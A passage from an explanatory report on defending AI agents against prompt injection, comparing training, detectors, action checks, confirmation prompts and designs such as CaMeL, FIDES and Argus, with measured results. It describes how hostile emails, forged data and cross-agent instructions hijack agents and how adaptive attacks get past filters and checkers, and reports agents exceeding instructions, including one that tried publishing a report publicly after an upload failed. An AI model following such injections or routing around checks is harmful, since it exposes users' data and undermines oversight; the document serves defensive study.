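Resistance to attacks can be misleading on its own, because training can also make a model worse at ordinary tasks. When Llama 3.1 8B was trained on RL-Hammer's attacks, the supervised version was hijacked in 6 cases and the reinforcement learning version in 10. But with no attack present, the supervised version completed only 15 of AgentDojo's 97 ordinary tasks, compared with 29 for the reinforcement learning version and 39 for the original model. Llama trained with PIPETTE's full method completed 40. The same method raised Qwen3-4B from 60 tasks to 63, a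 gain too small to prove an improvement but good evidence that the training did no serious damage.

Guo and colleagues dealt with the problem by adding harmless requests that look forbidden to the training, such as asking for a password that the developer has said isn't secret. The model fails these tasks if it refuses. When they left these tasks out, average resistance rose slightly, from 94.1 to 95.7 percent, but the model's helpfulness score in safety-sensitive conversations fell from 77 to 61 percent. Even with these tasks included, the retrained model did a little worse in comparisons of everyday chat.

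The number of completed tasks can also mislead, because an agent may finish both the user's task and the attacker's in the same run. In the 40 hard cases, Qwen3.6-27B with a rival defence called SecOPD finished the user's task 37 times, one more than with PIPETTE, but the attacker hijacked it 12 times. A vendor should report the share of ordinary tasks the agent completes when there is no attack, and the share of attacked runs in which it finishes the user's task and does nothing for the attacker.

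### What training can guarantee

Training can make a model less likely to follow injections, but none of these methods guarantees that it will refuse the next one, even if it has refused every one so far. They also mostly target instructions, so forged data like that of Choi and colleagues may still get through. For example, PIPETTE's checks might well allow a payment to a forged account number, because the user asked to pay the bill.

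OpenAI argues that the risk can still become manageable. It compares prompt injection to online scams, which nobody expects to eliminate but people and companies can make rarer and harder to run. If a laboratory finds new attacks before criminals do and retrains its models quickly, each successful attack takes more work to develop and is useful for less time. The evidence supports part of this argument. The best current models mostly ignore crude attacks, and Irarrázaval's public challenge ended without a leak.

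The opposing view is that an attacker needs only one success and can keep trying. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each attempt has a 1 percent chance of success, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once. Anthropic calls a 1 percent success rate a "meaningful risk". The attacker can also spread the attempts over many victims. If an email works once in a thousand times, sending it to 10,000 users of the same assistant will hijack the assistant for about ten of them. Attackers who adapt to a defence do better, and *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that they got past published defences.

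Both views can be right about different systems. If the worst an attack could do is spoil a summary, and the provider notices and blocks repeated attempts, a well-trained model may be enough protection. If one successful attack would empty a bank account, a low failure rate only delays the loss, and the attacker may be able to practise in private using their own account with the provider. The family should choose the assistant whose model resists best, since it will be no less convenient to use, but they should still not let it unlock the front door.

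## Filtering inputs and asking the user to confirm

A developer who can't retrain a model can still put checks around it. A detector, usually a second model, examines what the agent is about to read or do, and the application stops whatever looks hostile. A confirmation prompt lets the user decide whether the agent should proceed. Neither check requires redesigning the product, but each lets some attacks through and interrupts ordinary work.

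### What a detector's errors cost

A detector scores each item, for example from 0 (harmless) to 1 (hostile). The developer chooses a threshold, and the application blocks everything that scores above it. A harmless item above the threshold is a false positive, and a hostile item below it is a miss. Raising the threshold reduces false positives but increases misses.

Whether a given error rate is acceptable depends on how rare attacks are. Suppose one email in 10,000 is hostile, and a detector catches 95 percent of hostile emails and wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless ones. If p is the share of emails that are hostile, d the share of those that the detector catches and f its false-positive rate, then

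false alarms per attack caught = f × (1 − p) ÷ (d × p) = 0.01 × 0.9999 ÷ (0.95 × 0.0001) ≈ 105.

For someone who receives 100 emails a day, the detector would raise a false alarm about once a day and catch an attack about once every 105 days. If the application deleted every flagged message, it would delete 105 genuine emails for each hostile one. If it sent an alert to a security team instead, more than 99 percent of the alerts would be false, and the team would probably stop reading them. To raise only one false alarm per attack caught, the detector would have to wrongly flag no more than about one harmless email in 10,500.

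The same detector works much better where attacks are common. If one message in ten were hostile, as might happen on a public form under attack, it would catch about ten attacks for each false alarm.

Automatic blocking therefore suits cases where a wrong decision does little harm. For example, a mail assistant can leave a flagged message out of its summary and tell the user, who can still read it in the inbox. Alternatively, the assistant could read the message but be unable to send anything for the rest of the session.

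### Detectors from Meta, Microsoft and Google

Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2 86M* describes a small model that developers can download and run themselves. The model labels text as malicious if the text explicitly tries to override earlier instructions, and as benign otherwise. The first version had a separate label for text that might make a model follow instructions by accident, but Meta dropped it because the category was too broad to be useful. So the model is not designed to catch an email like the one in EchoLeak, which read like normal business correspondence.

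In Meta's own test on English jailbreaks, Prompt Guard 2 caught 97.5 percent of attacks with a false-positive rate of 1 percent. On AgentDojo, which is more relevant to agents, Prompt Guard 2 prevented 81.2 percent of attacks at a setting that reduced the agents' usefulness by 3 percent. Three competing detectors prevented between 12.9 and 22.2 percent with the same reduction in usefulness.

Results also vary with the test set. *Prompt Guard*, a documentation page from Mozilla.ai, reports that the model caught 97 percent of attacks in one set and wrongly flagged 3 percent of the harmless texts in another. In a third, its F1 score, which combines misses and false alarms, was only 0.24 out of 1. The sets probably differ in what they count as an attack, so a developer should test a detector on the kind of text that the product will handle.

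Long documents cause more false alarms. Prompt Guard reads at most 512 tokens at a time, or a little under 400 words, so the application has to split anything longer and scan each piece. If each piece independently has a 1 percent chance of a false alarm, a harmless document of ten pieces has a nearly 10 percent chance of causing at least one (1 − 0.99¹⁰). Splitting may also separate the fragments of an attack like the one Lee and colleagues tested.

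Microsoft sells a detector, Prompt Shields, as part of its cloud service. According to Microsoft's documentation, it scans for attacks by the user and for attacks in documents, emails and web pages. For the second kind, the developer can choose to scan the user's input, tool results or both. An agent that fetches its own mail needs the scan on tool results. The developer also decides whether a detection blocks the text or only adds a note to the record.

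The documentation gives no detection or false-positive rates, so a buyer has to measure them. An easy way to count false alarms is to run the detector for a few weeks without blocking. Microsoft also suggests exempting trusted sources from the scan if there are too many false alarms. This can be risky, because bunq's transaction records would have looked like a trusted source.

Gemini's detectors are one layer of a defence that also includes reminders to the model, link checks and confirmation prompts. Google trains the detectors on attacks that outside researchers reported through its reward programme. If only some of the emails or files needed for an answer contain hostile instructions, Gemini leaves those out and answers from the rest. If all of them do, it blocks the answer.

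When someone discovers a new attack, Google can block it with a rule while it updates the detectors. According to Gavish, Google updates them by generating variants of the attack, retraining the detectors on some variants and testing them on the rest. Google measures its products with and without each improvement but has not published the rates.

Anthropic published such a comparison for its Chrome extension in 2025. The extension's original safeguards reduced the success rate of Anthropic's own attacker against Claude Sonnet 4.5 only from 13.8 to 10.8 percent. Better detectors and a better response to what they found reduced it to 1.9 percent, according to Anthropic. A buyer therefore learns little from hearing that a product "has a classifier".

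Encrypted instructions got past the input screening of Grok and Gemini in August 2026, according to SC Media's *New attack bypasses AI guardrails by encrypting malicious prompts* (2026).

### Cleaning the text, and the weak tests behind a perfect score

A second model can remove the hostile part of an email instead of blocking the whole message. Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025), in *Indirect Prompt Injections*, tested two "firewalls" between an agent and its tools. The Sanitizer uses the user's request and each tool result to produce a version of the result without any suspicious instructions. The Minimizer removes from each outgoing tool call any private data that the task doesn't need. The table gives their results for GPT-4o on AgentDojo.

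| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 83% |
| Conventional detector | 8% | 41% |
| Minimizer | 18% | 70% |
| Sanitizer | 0% | 74% |
| Both firewalls | 0% | 58% |

The conventional detector halved the number of ordinary tasks that the agent completed. On another set of tasks, it cut the share completed from 52 to 7 percent. The Sanitizer stopped more attacks and reduced task completion far less. The researchers examined nine tasks that the agent often failed with the Sanitizer in place, and only two failed because the Sanitizer had removed something necessary.

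Bhagwatkar and colleagues thought the tests were too easy to show that they had solved the problem, since many of the attacks used fixed phrases and conspicuous tags. They therefore attacked the Sanitizer in three stages on AgentDojo's Slack tasks, moving to the next stage only when the previous one failed. AgentDojo's existing attacks never succeeded. Attacks disguised as trustworthy background information succeeded in 12.5 percent of cases. Attacks that a model tailored to the defence and revised up to ten times succeeded in another 17.5 percent, for a total of 30 percent. The failure rate of a rival filter, which finds and deletes injected text, rose from 8 to 75.5 percent.

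The study also found faults in the tests themselves:

- Some of AgentDojo's attacks replaced information that the agent needed, such as the amount on a bill, so the agent failed the task even if it ignored the attack. Repairing this and some overly strict scoring raised the share of tasks that GPT-4o completed under attack from 61 to 72 percent.
- Agent Security Bench forced the attacker's tools into the agent's selection and then counted any use of them as a successful attack. When the agent could choose its own tools, the success rate fell from about 70 to 9 percent.
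- InjecAgent doesn't measure ordinary tasks at all, so a filter that deleted every tool result would get a perfect score.

Weak attacks make a defence look better than it is, while faults in Agent Security Bench made agents look worse than they were.

### Checking what the agent is about to do

An input filter searches the text the agent reads for attacks. An action check compares the agent's next step with the user's request. If the user asked for a summary of a web page and the agent tries to send a file of passwords to an unknown address, the check can block the call. It does not have to identify what caused the call, so it can stop an attack whose wording no filter would recognise.

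Claude Code uses both methods. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that one model scans tool results and adds a warning to any that look hostile, and a second model checks risky tool calls before they run. The second model receives the user's messages and the tool calls but not the tool results, so hostile text in a web page can't reach it directly. Anthropic also withholds the agent's explanations, because a hijacked agent might give persuasive reasons for a dangerous call. As a result, the second model can lack information it needs. For example, if the agent cancels "job 123", the model can't determine whether the agent looked up that number or invented it.

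*Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes a similar check on the agent in Google's Chrome browser, called the User Alignment Critic. It receives only a description of each proposed action, never the unfiltered page. OpenAI's checker for Codex also reads shortened tool results and can look things up, according to *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026). This gives it more information, but an attacker's text may reach it.

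Action checks make errors too. Anthropic's check uses two stages to limit false positives. A quick first stage stops anything doubtful, and a slower second stage reconsiders only what the first one stopped. On 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's staff, adding the second stage cut the false-positive rate from 8.5 to 0.4 percent. But the second stage also let through some dangerous actions that the first had stopped. The share of misses rose from 6.6 to 17 percent on 52 dangerous actions from real sessions, and it rose from 1.8 to 5.7 percent on 1,000 artificial attempts to steal data.

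The 52 actions came from agents exceeding their instructions, not from prompt injection. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the checker detected the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to, for example because the user had approved something similar earlier. False positives matter less here than in a mail filter, since a blocked agent can usually find another way to do the task. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the application asks a person.

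Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test such checks against prompt injection in July 2026. The testers tried 72 attacks ten times each, and none succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 with the checks on. But the average success rate without the checks was only 0.09 percent, so there was almost nothing for them to prevent. The results for GPT-5.6 Sol are better evidence of a check's value, because OpenAI's own check reduced the success rate from 19.0 to 5.8 percent. The attacks had been developed against an older Claude model and were not adapted to either company's check.

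Meta offers a similar combination that developers can run themselves. *Cybersecurity for Agents*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Meta's action check caught 83 percent of attacks with 2.5 percent false positives. Together with Prompt Guard and a scanner for insecure code, it cut the success rate of attacks on AgentDojo from 17.6 to 1.7 percent.

Action checks are weakest when the attacker's goal resembles the user's, as with a payment to a forged account number.

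### Why people approve by habit

Microsoft relies on the user's consent where it can't sufficiently detect or prevent the harm in another way. Copilot in Outlook, for example, can draft a reply, but the user has to approve and send it. Confirmation works well there because the user knows what the reply should contain and has a reason to read it, but it works badly when an agent interrupts someone dozens of times with technical requests that are nearly all harmless.

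Users of Claude Code approve 97 percent of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The company had earlier reported 93 percent. A high rate proves little by itself, since most requests probably deserve approval. Anthropic therefore had a research company test 1,053 paid participants on coding tasks. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Of the participants, 143 (13.6 percent) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts.

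Anthropic's action check blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands. The participants caught only six that it missed, so using both would have blocked 943. The participants had little to lose because they were not working on their own projects, and Anthropic published the result to support a change to its product. But the gap between the participants and the check is too large for these facts to explain fully. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

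People also look for ways to make the prompts stop. In a small study for *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 13 of 16 participants chose "Always Allow" just to dismiss prompts, and only three read them carefully. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging or mishandling files. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt showed a command but not what it would do. Researchers who interview or survey users can easily mistake such habits for trust. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) warns that software developers who keep approving requests may be tired or under pressure to deliver.

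### What a good request shows

A confirmation prompt should state the exact action, the recipient and the data involved. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, explain why a file name isn't enough. In their example, a user tells an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. A hostile note makes the agent copy the full invoices into a file called report.csv, and the agent then asks permission to send that file to the auditor. The tool, recipient and file name all look right, so the user can't tell from them that the file contains the full invoices.

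The researchers gave 80 volunteers one of four kinds of prompt. Each volunteer made 12 decisions, half of them about requests that broke the user's instructions.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55% | 92% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the tool call | 43% | 90% | 23 seconds |
| Those details, the user's original instructions and a full log | 33% | 88% | 39 seconds |
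| The same facts, with the consequence stated in a sentence | 24% | 86% | 33 seconds |

In the invoice example, the last version stated that the agent had built the attachment from raw invoice rows and would send it to the auditor. Most of the improvement came from showing more information. The further gain from stating the consequence could be due to chance, because the 95 percent interval for the adjusted difference runs from 20 points fewer unsafe approvals to 4 points more. Real users would meet far fewer unsafe requests than these volunteers did, which increases the risk that they approve requests out of habit.

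If the family's assistant tries to email last year's tax return to an address the family has never written to, the confirmation prompt should say so, rather than just ask "Allow the assistant to send an email?" It should also quote the request the assistant is supposed to be carrying out, such as "reply to the plumber". As with home devices, ordinary code should write the prompt from the actual tool call, so that a "yes" can't approve something else, as it did in Yair's attack on Android. If any detail changes after the user approves, the application has to ask again.

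The confirmation request also has to be easy to check. *Are You Sure?* (2026), a study in which attackers used agents to deceive 303 people in simulated tasks, recommends warnings that interrupt users and let them check quickly. For example, when a user asks Gemini to clear a Saturday that has three events, Gemini lists them before deleting them.

### Asking about everything or only about what can't be undone

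Asking the user to confirm every action produces long runs of prompts, and Anthropic's participants caught the fewest dangerous commands after such runs. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) compared this approach with more selective prompts. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass.

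One group had to approve all 18 actions and blocked 59.6 percent of the unwanted ones. For another group, a model approved eight actions itself and asked about the other ten, which included all seven unwanted ones. This group blocked 53.9 percent, a difference that could be due to chance, and spent 120 seconds on its decisions instead of 142. The session was too short to show much fatigue, so it probably understates the advantage of asking less often. But the selective prompts worked only because the model had asked about every unwanted action, since users can't refuse an action they aren't asked about.

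A third group wrote its own rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. This group blocked only about 40 percent of the unwanted actions. Participants chose "ask me" for 81 percent of their rules, then approved two-thirds of the unwanted actions when prompted. Setting many rules to "ask" therefore offers less protection than it appears to.

Yan's model selected actions by whether they fitted the task rather than whether they were irreversible. Irreversibility is easier to check in ordinary code, because it depends mostly on which tool is used. Chrome's agent both consults a fixed list of sensitive sites, such as banks, and tries to stop before purchases, payments and messages. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests showing users whether an action can be undone and warning them more strongly when it can't.

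Sending data out is irreversible too, but most systems can't ask about every web address without flooding the user with prompts, so an allow-list works better there. Developers can also make some actions reversible. If deleted mail stays in a bin for 30 days, the assistant can tidy the inbox without asking. The rule still doesn't protect against several harmless-looking steps that combine into an attack, as with report.csv, unless the last confirmation prompt shows where the data came from.

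Asking the user to confirm only at the end of a task is too late to stop an email that the agent has already sent. Users pay more attention when they approve a plan at the start. Claude Code's users reject 39 percent of its plans but only 3 percent of its permission requests, though many of the plan rejections may concern quality rather than security. If the user approves a plan before the agent reads a hostile email, the plan gives protection only if the software prevents the agent from departing from it.

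Refusing a request may not stop the agent either, because agents often try another way to do the same thing. When an upload to an internal drive failed at Anthropic, Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site, but the action check stopped it. If the family refuses to let the assistant email the tax return, the application should also block it from sharing the file by link.

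## Designing the system so that injected instructions cannot steer it

Training, filters and confirmation prompts all make an attack less likely to succeed. A designer can also assume that some email will eventually fool the model, and build the software so that a fooled model can do little harm. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) sets the rule that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must have no way to trigger an action with harmful side effects. A model that resists 99 attacks in 100 doesn't satisfy this rule, so ordinary code has to enforce it.

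### Least privilege, one task at a time

Least privilege means giving each part of a system only the permissions that its current job requires. Developers can start by removing permissions that no task needs, and the application can then choose the tools for each request. If someone asks for a summary of the morning's mail, the session only needs a tool for reading mail. If one of those emails tells the assistant to switch off the boiler, the assistant can't do it because the session has no tool for it.

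Separate tasks also need separate sessions. If the assistant reads a hostile web page while looking up trains, the page stays in the context for the rest of the session. When the family then asks for help with a letter from the bank, the context contains both the letter and the page's instructions. Starting a new session removes those instructions, unless the assistant saved them to memory. The family then has to repeat some details, such as which train they chose.

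The application has to choose the tools before the model reads anything from outside. AgentDojo includes a simple version called the tool filter, in which a model picks the tools needed for the user's request and the software disables the rest. *The Same Zero* (2026) reports 576 attacked runs on AgentDojo's banking tasks with the model DeepSeek-chat. The filter cut the attack success rate from 4.3 percent to zero, but also the share of tasks completed from 86.6 to 25.0 percent. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) found a similar loss on other tasks, because the filter removed tools that looked unnecessary at first but were essential later. A developer who knows what the product is for can probably do better by writing a fixed list of tools for each kind of task.

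An agent limited to a short list of actions can still do harm. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) notes that an agent allowed to send mail can put private data into a plausible email. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe an assistant that can only find and move files, which an attacker could still use to move sensitive files to a public network drive.

### One model plans and another reads

In *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, Willison (2023) proposed splitting the assistant into two models. A privileged model receives the user's request and can call tools, but never reads outside text. A quarantined model reads outside text but has no tools. A controller, which is ordinary software, sits between them.

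Suppose the user asks for a summary of the latest email. The privileged model sends the controller a command to fetch the email and store it under a name such as $VAR1, then a command to summarize $VAR1. The controller replaces the name with the email's text, sends the request to the quarantined model and stores the summary as $VAR2. The privileged model receives only a notice that the summary is ready, then sends a command to display $VAR2. If the email contains hostile instructions, the quarantined model may follow them, but it can only output text.

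Willison allowed one exception. If the quarantined model has to choose from a fixed set of categories, the controller can check that the answer is one of them and pass it on.

Willison also called the solution "pretty bad". It makes an assistant harder to build and less pleasant to use, and a single programming mistake that passes outside text to the privileged model removes the protection. The displayed summary can still trick the user, for instance into copying private text and pasting it into an attacker's website.

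A more serious flaw, found two years later, is that hostile text can change the data the quarantined model extracts. If a user asks the assistant to send Bob a document, and Bob's email address is in the meeting notes, the quarantined model has to extract that address. Hostile text in the notes can make it return the attacker's address instead. The privileged model never reads the address, so it sends the document to the attacker. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026), a formal analysis of such designs, confirms that an injection can't add a tool call to the plan but can make the quarantined model give a wrong answer, which the plan then uses. In one of its examples, the quarantined model copies private notes into a reply that the plan sends.

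### CaMeL, and a message to the plumber

CaMeL, short for "capabilities for machine learning", is a system from Google DeepMind that fixes this flaw. Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues presented it in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). It works as follows:

1. The privileged model receives the user's request and the descriptions of the tools, and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python.
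2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program line by line and makes the tool calls. The privileged model doesn't receive the results.
3. When the program needs a fact from an email or web page, the interpreter passes the text to the quarantined model, which returns a value.
4. The interpreter labels every value with its source and the people who may read it. A value computed from other values inherits their labels.
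5. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels against a policy, and allows the call, blocks it or asks the user. The policies are themselves small Python functions, as *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains.

Suppose a pipe has burst in the flat of Anna, a friend of the family, and she has emailed them the address. Someone tells the household assistant: "Send the plumber the address from Anna's email." The privileged model might write this program:

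```
mail    = latest_email(sender = "Anna")
address = ask_quarantined("Which street address does this give?", mail)
plumber = find_contact("plumber")
send_email(to = plumber, body = address)
```

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, give a compact rule for such labels. If the interpreter combines values x and y into z, then

writers(z) = writers(x) ∪ writers(y)

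readers(z) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y).

In words: anyone who could write either value may have influenced the result, and only people who may read both values may read it. The program above produces these labels:

| Value | Source | Who may have influenced it | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| mail | The mailbox | Anna | Anna and the family |
| address | The quarantined model's answer about mail | Anna, and the family through the question | Anna and the family |
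| plumber | The family's contacts | The family | The family |

Suppose the policy allows an email to be sent only if nobody outside the family influenced the choice of recipient and the recipient is allowed to read the content. The call meets the first condition because the plumber's details come from the family's own contacts. It fails the second because the plumber isn't among the people allowed to read Anna's email. The interpreter pauses the call and shows the family the prompt "Send the plumber '14 Mill Lane', taken from Anna's email?" A looser policy could treat the family's request as permission, since it named both the email and the plumber. That would save the family a prompt, but they couldn't check the address before it was sent.

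If an attacker has taken over Anna's account, the email might also tell the assistant to forward every password-reset message to a stranger. This instruction may completely control the quarantined model's output, but the model has no tools, and the program contains no call that forwards mail. At worst, the model can return a strange value for the address. The developer can limit this by rejecting any value too long to be a street address.

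CaMeL also handles the flaw in Willison's design. If the family had asked the assistant to write to "the plumber Anna recommends", the recipient would have come from Anna's email. The label would show this, and the interpreter would ask the family before sending anything.

A false address would still get through. If the email gives the address of an empty house across town, the program runs as written and the plumber goes there. The labels record only where a value came from, so they don't show whether it is true. Choi and colleagues found that false data posing as trusted data succeeded up to 50 percent of the time against agent defences that held the success rate of injected instructions to 0.7 percent or less. The program blocks one version of their attack. It finds Anna's message using the sender field supplied by the mail service, so a forged "email from Anna" inside a stranger's message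 wouldn't be selected. If the program instead gave the whole inbox to the quarantined model and asked which message was Anna's, the forgery might work.

*CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) describes how the design can also improve privacy. Extracting an address is easier than writing a program, so the quarantined model could be small enough to run on the family's own computer. The company that provides the privileged model would then receive the request but not the mail.

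### How well CaMeL works in independent tests

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested CaMeL on a version of AgentDojo in which an orchestrator divides the work between specialised agents, such as one for email and one for the calendar. Each of five models faced 949 attacked cases. The average attack success rate fell from 12.9 percent without CaMeL to 0.2 percent with it. Most of the improvement came from older models. The rate fell from 36.1 to 0.5 percent for GPT-4.1 and from 24.6 to 0.4 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. For Claude Fable 5 it fell from 1.5 percent to zero, and GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without CaMeL. The researchers set no policies, so these figures show the effect of the fixed program alone.

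All the attacks that still succeeded crossed from one agent to another. In a demonstration, a user asked the system to summarise job applicants and send the summary to a colleague on Slack. The orchestrator fetched the records, summarised them and pasted the summary into its instruction to a notification agent. That agent treated the whole instruction as its user's request, including a sentence that an attacker had planted in the database, and emailed the applicants' details to an outside address. The calendar attack on Gemini crossed between agents in a similar way. Peters-Gill and colleagues then made the orchestrator send instructions and data through separate channels, and no attack succeeded after that.

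CaMeL reduces usefulness much more. On AssetOpsBench, a set of industrial maintenance tasks, it lowered the share of completed tasks by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. The separate channels lowered the share by another 3.2 points on average.

*SecureClaw* (2026) reports a rerun of CaMeL on the original AgentDojo. None of 629 attacks succeeded, but the agent completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks. With no defence, the five models in the study by Peters-Gill and colleagues completed an average of 71 percent of the same tasks. The two tests used different setups, and *SecureClaw* compares CaMeL with the system it introduces, so CaMeL may reduce task completion by less than these figures suggest. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes CaMeL's task performance as comparable to that of an unprotected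 agent, but it gives no figures, and both of the newer tests suggest that description is too generous.

*SecureClaw* also gives results for two less rigid designs, which check each call but let the agent choose its next step as it goes. SecureClaw itself completed 59 tasks and let 4 attacks through. Progent, which controls access to tools with rules that can change during a task, also completed 59 tasks but let 24 attacks through.

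### FIDES: letting the agent read a little

Microsoft's FIDES (Costa et al.) uses labels like CaMeL's, but the model plans one step at a time instead of fixing the whole program in advance. When a tool returns untrusted data, FIDES stores that data in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. Trusted parts of the result stay visible. The model can inspect a variable, but the whole context then counts as untrusted, and the policy blocks consequential actions from that point on.

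FIDES also has a compromise for tasks that depend on what an email says. Suppose the user asks the assistant to check three emails for a meeting request and, if there is one, add it to the calendar. A quarantined model reads the emails and answers only yes or no. The policy can allow the planning model to read that answer, because one bit is too little to carry an instruction. If the answer is yes, the quarantined model extracts the date and the names into a variable, which goes straight to the calendar tool.

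Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. Attacks succeeded 152 times against an ordinary agent, 21 times against FIDES without its policy checks, and never against FIDES with them. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed when there was no attack.

| AgentDojo tasks | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent with policy checks | FIDES with policy checks |
|---|---|---|---|
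| Email, calendar and files | 75.0 | 37.0 | 59.0 |
| Travel | 70.0 | 73.0 | 41.0 |
| Banking | 98.8 | 37.5 | 52.5 |
| Slack | 93.3 | 20.0 | 47.6 |

Costa and colleagues emphasise that FIDES completes 8 percentage points more tasks on average than an ordinary agent under the same checks. However, it completes about 34 points fewer than an agent with no protection. FIDES does better with a stronger model, completing 68 percent of the travel tasks with OpenAI's o1, compared with 41 percent with a weaker model.

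The test favored FIDES in one respect. The researchers marked a data field as untrusted if any of AgentDojo's attacks used it. A real system owner doesn't know in advance which fields an attacker will use, and might mark payment descriptions as trusted, as bunq could easily have done.

Labels also miss leaks that don't involve copying any data. If a program takes one branch when a private note contains "yes" and another when it contains "no", anyone who can observe which branch ran learns one bit of the note. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* gives an example in which CaMeL-style labels fail for this reason. Paul's alphabet pages worked on the same principle. Costa and colleagues deliberately accept this gap because closing it would mean blocking almost every outgoing action after the agent had read anything private.

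### Six patterns for narrower agents

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that anyone can make a general-purpose agent reliably safe with current language models. They suggest building agents that do less, and describe six patterns for doing so.

| Pattern | How it works | What an attacker can still do | What it rules out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model turns a request into one of a fixed set of commands and never reads the results | Nothing through outside text | Requests that nobody foresaw |
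| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before it reads anything | Change what goes into a call, such as the text of an email | Steps that depend on earlier results |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and gives a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Get its own document misjudged | Tasks that don't divide by document |
| Dual model | The privileged and quarantined models described above | Falsify the values the plan uses | Plans that need to read outside text |
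| Code, then execute | The model writes a program, as in CaMeL | Falsify values, within the limits of the policy | Steps that the program didn't foresee |
| Context minimisation | The application deletes the user's request before the model writes its answer | Use hostile text in the data that remains | Answers that depend on how the user put the question |

The patterns suit different parts of a household assistant. An action selector is enough for "dim the lights", because the model only has to pick a command. Map-reduce would suit a request to find this month's bills and send them to an accountant. A separate model call reads each attachment and answers whether it is a bill, so a hostile attachment can be wrongly included but can't affect the others or change the recipient.

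The patterns come with ten case studies, which analyse designs on paper and don't measure attack rates. According to the case study of a mail and calendar assistant, a fixed plan doesn't protect the text of an outgoing reply. A hostile email could make the assistant hide private data in that reply using characters the user can't see.

### Checking actions in the operating system

All of these designs require developers to rebuild the agent. *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection* (Kashyap, Shivakumar and colleagues, November 2026) describes Argus, a system that leaves the agent unchanged and checks its requests to the operating system. Any program must go through the kernel, the core of the operating system, to open a file, start another program or connect to a network. Argus intercepts these requests on Linux computers.

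Argus first records what the user typed, using a route that outside text can't reach. A model lists the files and network addresses that the request mentions, and ordinary code discards any that the user's words don't support. The agent can then work freely in its own folder, but Argus pauses any attempt to send data, change files elsewhere or delete files that existed before the session. It checks each attempt against the list, and a small language model judges the cases that the list doesn't settle. Argus also tracks which programs have read passwords and keys, and it continues to do so when one program reads a key and another tries to send it. When Argus finds a violation, it stops only that command, so the agent can try another way to finish the task. After ten violations, it ends the session.

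The researchers tested Argus on 126 attack scenarios with an agent that works by typing commands. They ran each scenario five times and counted the attack as successful if it worked even once.

| Model | Attacks that succeeded without Argus | With Argus | Tasks completed without Argus | With Argus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 97.3% | 38.9% | 98.4% | 98.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 55.9% | 27.9% | 100.0% | 98.4% |
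| Claude Opus 4.7 | 8.1% | 0.0% | 96.8% | 96.8% |
| GLM-5.2 | 56.8% | 36.9% | 98.4% | 97.6% |

Argus barely reduces the number of tasks completed, but it lets far more attacks succeed than the other designs did in their own tests. It works best against attacks that run a strange program or steal a key. When the hostile text was in an ordinary file, web page or search result, Argus stopped only 20 to 47 percent of attacks on every model except Claude Opus 4.7. This is because reading a file or opening a page looks the same whether or not an attacker asked for it.

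The researchers also compared Argus with CaMeL on GPT-5.1. Argus prevented 61.1 percent of the attacks and CaMeL 54.8 percent, a difference of eight scenarios. The agent completed 98.2 percent of its tasks with Argus and 77.0 percent with CaMeL. CaMeL's security score is surprisingly low given its near-perfect results elsewhere. Fifteen scenarios put the hostile text in the user's request, which CaMeL trusts by design, but that explains only part of the drop. The test also came from Argus's developers and suits a defence that monitors commands.

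Argus makes the most sense for coding agents. It would do little for the family, whose assistant probably runs on its provider's servers. Even if the assistant ran on a home computer, commands to lock and unlock a door might go to the same permitted address.

### Who writes the policies?

CaMeL's developers acknowledge that someone has to write and maintain its policies. This worries Willison, who has worked on application security for two decades, because even specialists struggle with complicated permission systems.

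It is easy to make mistakes when checking where a call sends data. *The Same Zero* describes a check that looked for the destination in fields with names such as "recipient" and "to". It missed the fields in AgentDojo's mail tool, which are named "recipients", "cc" and "bcc".

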